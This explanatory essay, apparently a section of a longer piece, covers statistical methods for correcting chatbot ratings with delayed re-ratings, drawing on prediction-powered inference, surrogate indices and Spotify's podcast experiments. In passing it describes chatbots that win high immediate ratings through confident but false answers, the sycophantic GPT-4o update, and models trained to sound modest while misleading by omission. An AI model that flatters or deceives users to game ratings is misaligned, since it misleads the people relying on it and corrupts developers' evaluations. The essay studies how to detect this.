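Suppose 10,000 immediate ratings average 4.1 out of 5. Two weeks later, 400 of the raters judge the same answers again, and their ratings fall by an average of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The corrected mean is 4.1 − 0.6 = 3.5. Its standard error is about 1.2/√400 = 0.06, so the margin of error is about 0.12.

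The sample has to be random. If the developer asked only people who had given five out of five, the average would probably fall even if nobody had changed their mind, because a five can only stay the same or drop.

The corrected mean estimates what the average rating would have been if all 10,000 people had rated late. It would still be too high if people kept believing something false that the chatbot had told them.

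Attrition can also make the correction wrong. Suppose about 570 people were invited back and the 400 who returned are 70% of them. If the ratings of the other 30% would have changed by −1.1 instead of −0.6, the average change among everyone invited would be 0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × (−1.1) = −0.75, and the corrected mean should be 3.35. The estimate of 3.5 would be 0.15 too high, which is more than its margin of error.

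Inviting more people wouldn't help if the same kinds of people kept dropping out. This could easily happen, since someone who has lost faith in a chatbot may ignore its surveys. It would be better to randomly pick 50 of the people who didn't reply and pay them more to answer. If all 50 answered, they could represent everyone who dropped out. The bias would disappear, and the standard error would be only slightly larger, at about 0.07.

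### When immediate ratings add little

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the same correction for a different problem. A scientist may have a machine-learning model's predictions for a huge number of proteins but reliable measurements for only a few. The method averages all the predictions, then subtracts the average error in the measured cases. Replacing predictions with immediate ratings and measurements with late ratings gives the formula above. The correction works even if the predictions are badly biased, as long as the measured cases are a fair sample of the rest.

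But adding biased ratings doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Suppose immediate and late ratings both have a standard deviation of 1. The developer could ignore the immediate ratings and average the 400 late ones. The standard error would be 1/√400 = 0.05, smaller than the 0.06 from the correction. When both kinds of rating vary equally, the correction is more precise than the late ratings alone only if the correlation between a person's two ratings is above about 0.5, and in this example it is 0.28.

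Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this problem by adjusting how much the predictions count. For ratings, the formula becomes:

corrected mean = λ × mean of all immediate ratings + mean of (late − λ × immediate) in the sample

Setting λ = 0 uses only the late ratings, and setting λ = 1 gives the original correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which uses this method to reduce the need for human labels, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. The developer can therefore choose the value that gives the smallest standard error. Here that value is about 0.27, which gives a standard error of 0.048, so adding the 10,000 immediate ratings hardly improves on using the 400 late ones alone.

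*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many reliable measurements a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as if they were measurements leads to samples that are too small. By a similar calculation, a developer would need about 360 late ratings per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two models. If 30% of people didn't return, the developer would need to invite about 520 per model.

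### Predicting the late rating of each answer

Subtracting 0.6 from every rating may give a better average, but it doesn't change which answer people appear to prefer, so a model trained on comparisons would learn the same thing as before. In the boiler example, the confident answer was rated 7.0 and the sounder one 6.5. After the correction, the confident answer would still be rated higher, at 6.4 compared with 5.9.

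To change the winner, the developer has to know which answers' ratings fall most over time. The developer could use the late sample to train a model that predicts an answer's late rating from its immediate rating, its length, how certain it sounds and how many claims it makes. These predictions could then replace the immediate ratings.

Economists use a similar prediction, called a surrogate index, to estimate long-term effects from early results. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) tested one on a California job-training program. It found that employment in the first six quarters could have been enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

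According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method depends on three assumptions. For a chatbot, they would mean the following:

- **Fair comparison:** the users who get the new chatbot don't differ systematically from those who get the old one, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measurements capture everything about the chatbot that affects the late rating. A false claim that the user discovers after ten days would break this assumption if nothing on the first day distinguished it from a true one.
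- **Comparability:** early measurements predict late ratings in the same way for the new chatbot as for the ones that supplied the data.

Companies that run websites and apps have tested how well early results predict later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely look good at first and turn out to be harmful, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighs the loss of reliability.

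Content quality is one of the exceptions, and the one that matters most for AI answers. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one for clickbait, for a randomly chosen group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Like a clickbait headline, a confident but wrong answer can please people before they find out it misled them.

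### Podcasts and 60-day listening

Spotify faces a similar conflict when it recommends new podcasts. It wants to find shows that people will still be listening to two months later, but it can't wait two months to judge each one. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed a system that updates its forecast every day. If people who discover a show return on the second, fifth and ninth days, the system raises its forecast of how much they will listen over the full 60 days. It also tracks how uncertain the forecast is, so it doesn't treat data from a few early listeners as conclusive.

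The researchers used Spotify's listening records to compare this system with two simpler ones. One rated a show only by whether people returned the next day, and the other waited for the full 60 days of results. In one simulation, 60 shows were available at a time and a new one replaced the oldest every day. Waiting did no better than using next-day returns, because a show's first full results arrived only as it was leaving the list. Compared with always recommending the best show, the system with daily updates lost less than half as much listening as either simpler system.

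Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, the daily updates increased 60-day listening per recommendation by more than 50% compared with the system that waited. Across all podcasts, listening time per recommendation rose by more than 10%, but people discovered slightly fewer shows, so a company that counted only discoveries would have rejected the daily updates despite the increase in listening.

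Early signs were useful because Spotify already had complete 60-day records for older shows. When the researchers left out what the system had learned from those records, it did about as badly in the simulation as the system that waited. A chatbot developer would similarly need full follow-ups on earlier models to interpret a small change in ratings after three days.

But ratings are harder to collect than listening records. Spotify can record every return to a podcast without asking the listener anything, while asking people repeatedly about the same AI answer may lead them to defend their first rating. Listening is also an imperfect measure of quality, because someone can enjoy a podcast for two months even though it misleads them.

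### Why each new model needs a fresh sample

A forecast based on old podcasts works only if new ones attract listeners in a similar way. The equivalent assumption is riskier for chatbots because developers train new models to get higher ratings, and this training can change how immediate ratings relate to late ones.

One participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues raised a similar problem, "metric gaming". Engagement after seven days may predict engagement after 60 days, but a company could raise the seven-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days. The early figure would then predict the later one less well. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same kind, and that it can become outdated as those experiments change.

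Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment shows how large the error could be. Once customers knew the outcome, ratings fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and rose by 0.02 for the one trained with simulated outcomes. If a developer had measured only the second chatbot's change and applied it to the first, the first chatbot's corrected rating would have been 3.76. Customers actually rated it 2.65 after learning the outcome, so the correction would have hidden that the chatbot misled them.

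These ratings changed because customers learned the outcome, and a correction for delay alone might vary less between models. No published experiment seems to have trained a chatbot on predicted late ratings and then checked whether the predictions still held. The predictions could fail if they penalise confident wording, because training could then produce answers that sound modest but mislead people by leaving things out.

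A developer therefore needs to collect new late ratings for each new model. It could train the model on immediate ratings, perhaps with simulated outcomes to shorten the wait, and use the late ratings to check the finished model before release. A few hundred people would be enough to detect a large drop. If their ratings fell much further than predicted, the developer would know not to trust the gain in immediate ratings.

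### A day, two weeks or two months

The best delay depends on how much persuasion it removes and how long the developer can wait. The table shows the estimated share of the immediate effect that would be gone after each delay. The figures for political attitudes are rough guesses about times when nobody surveyed the participants. They come from the two earlier curves that fit both the one-month and ten-month results.

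| Delay | Political attitudes | HPV vaccination plans | Conspiracy beliefs | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3–9% | Not measured | Not measured | 2% |
| Two weeks | 38–48% | About half or more | No loss detected at ten days | 29% |
| Two months | 71–79% | Probably most, based on 45 days | No loss detected | Over 100% |

Too little persuasion fades in a day to justify delaying ratings that long. A day's delay might help more with flattery if its appeal wears off overnight, but that doesn't seem to have been tested. Collecting a sample of ratings after one day could still provide a baseline. Almost no persuasion should have faded by then, so a change in ratings would mostly show how inconsistently people rate the same output.

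A two-week delay is more practical than a two-month one because the results would arrive while a typical leading model was still ahead. But raters would need to remember the answers well. In the boiler example, the sounder answer wins after two weeks only if the homeowner retains 78% to 93% of her original knowledge of the answers' quality. After two months she would need only 32% to 44%, because more of the persuasion would have faded. Whether people remember that much of a chatbot's advice after two months is unknown, so the longer delay might not give better ratings.

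For beliefs that last as long as those about conspiracies, neither delay would help much, and a developer would do better to pay for fact-checks.

A developer that doesn't know how quickly persuasion fades could split the late sample, asking one group for ratings after two weeks and another after two months. It could use the two-week results to decide whether to release the model. The two-month results would probably come after a rival had overtaken the model, but they would show how far the developer could trust two-week ratings when evaluating the next one.

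### What OpenAI says about long-term ratings

It is unclear whether any AI company trains its models on delayed ratings. The closest public statement seems to be OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published about three months after the company withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The post doesn't explain how or mention asking users to re-rate old answers.

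OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are easy to measure, but they have the same weakness as podcast listening. A user may come back because ChatGPT solved a problem, or because it convinced them of something false and keeps agreeing with them.
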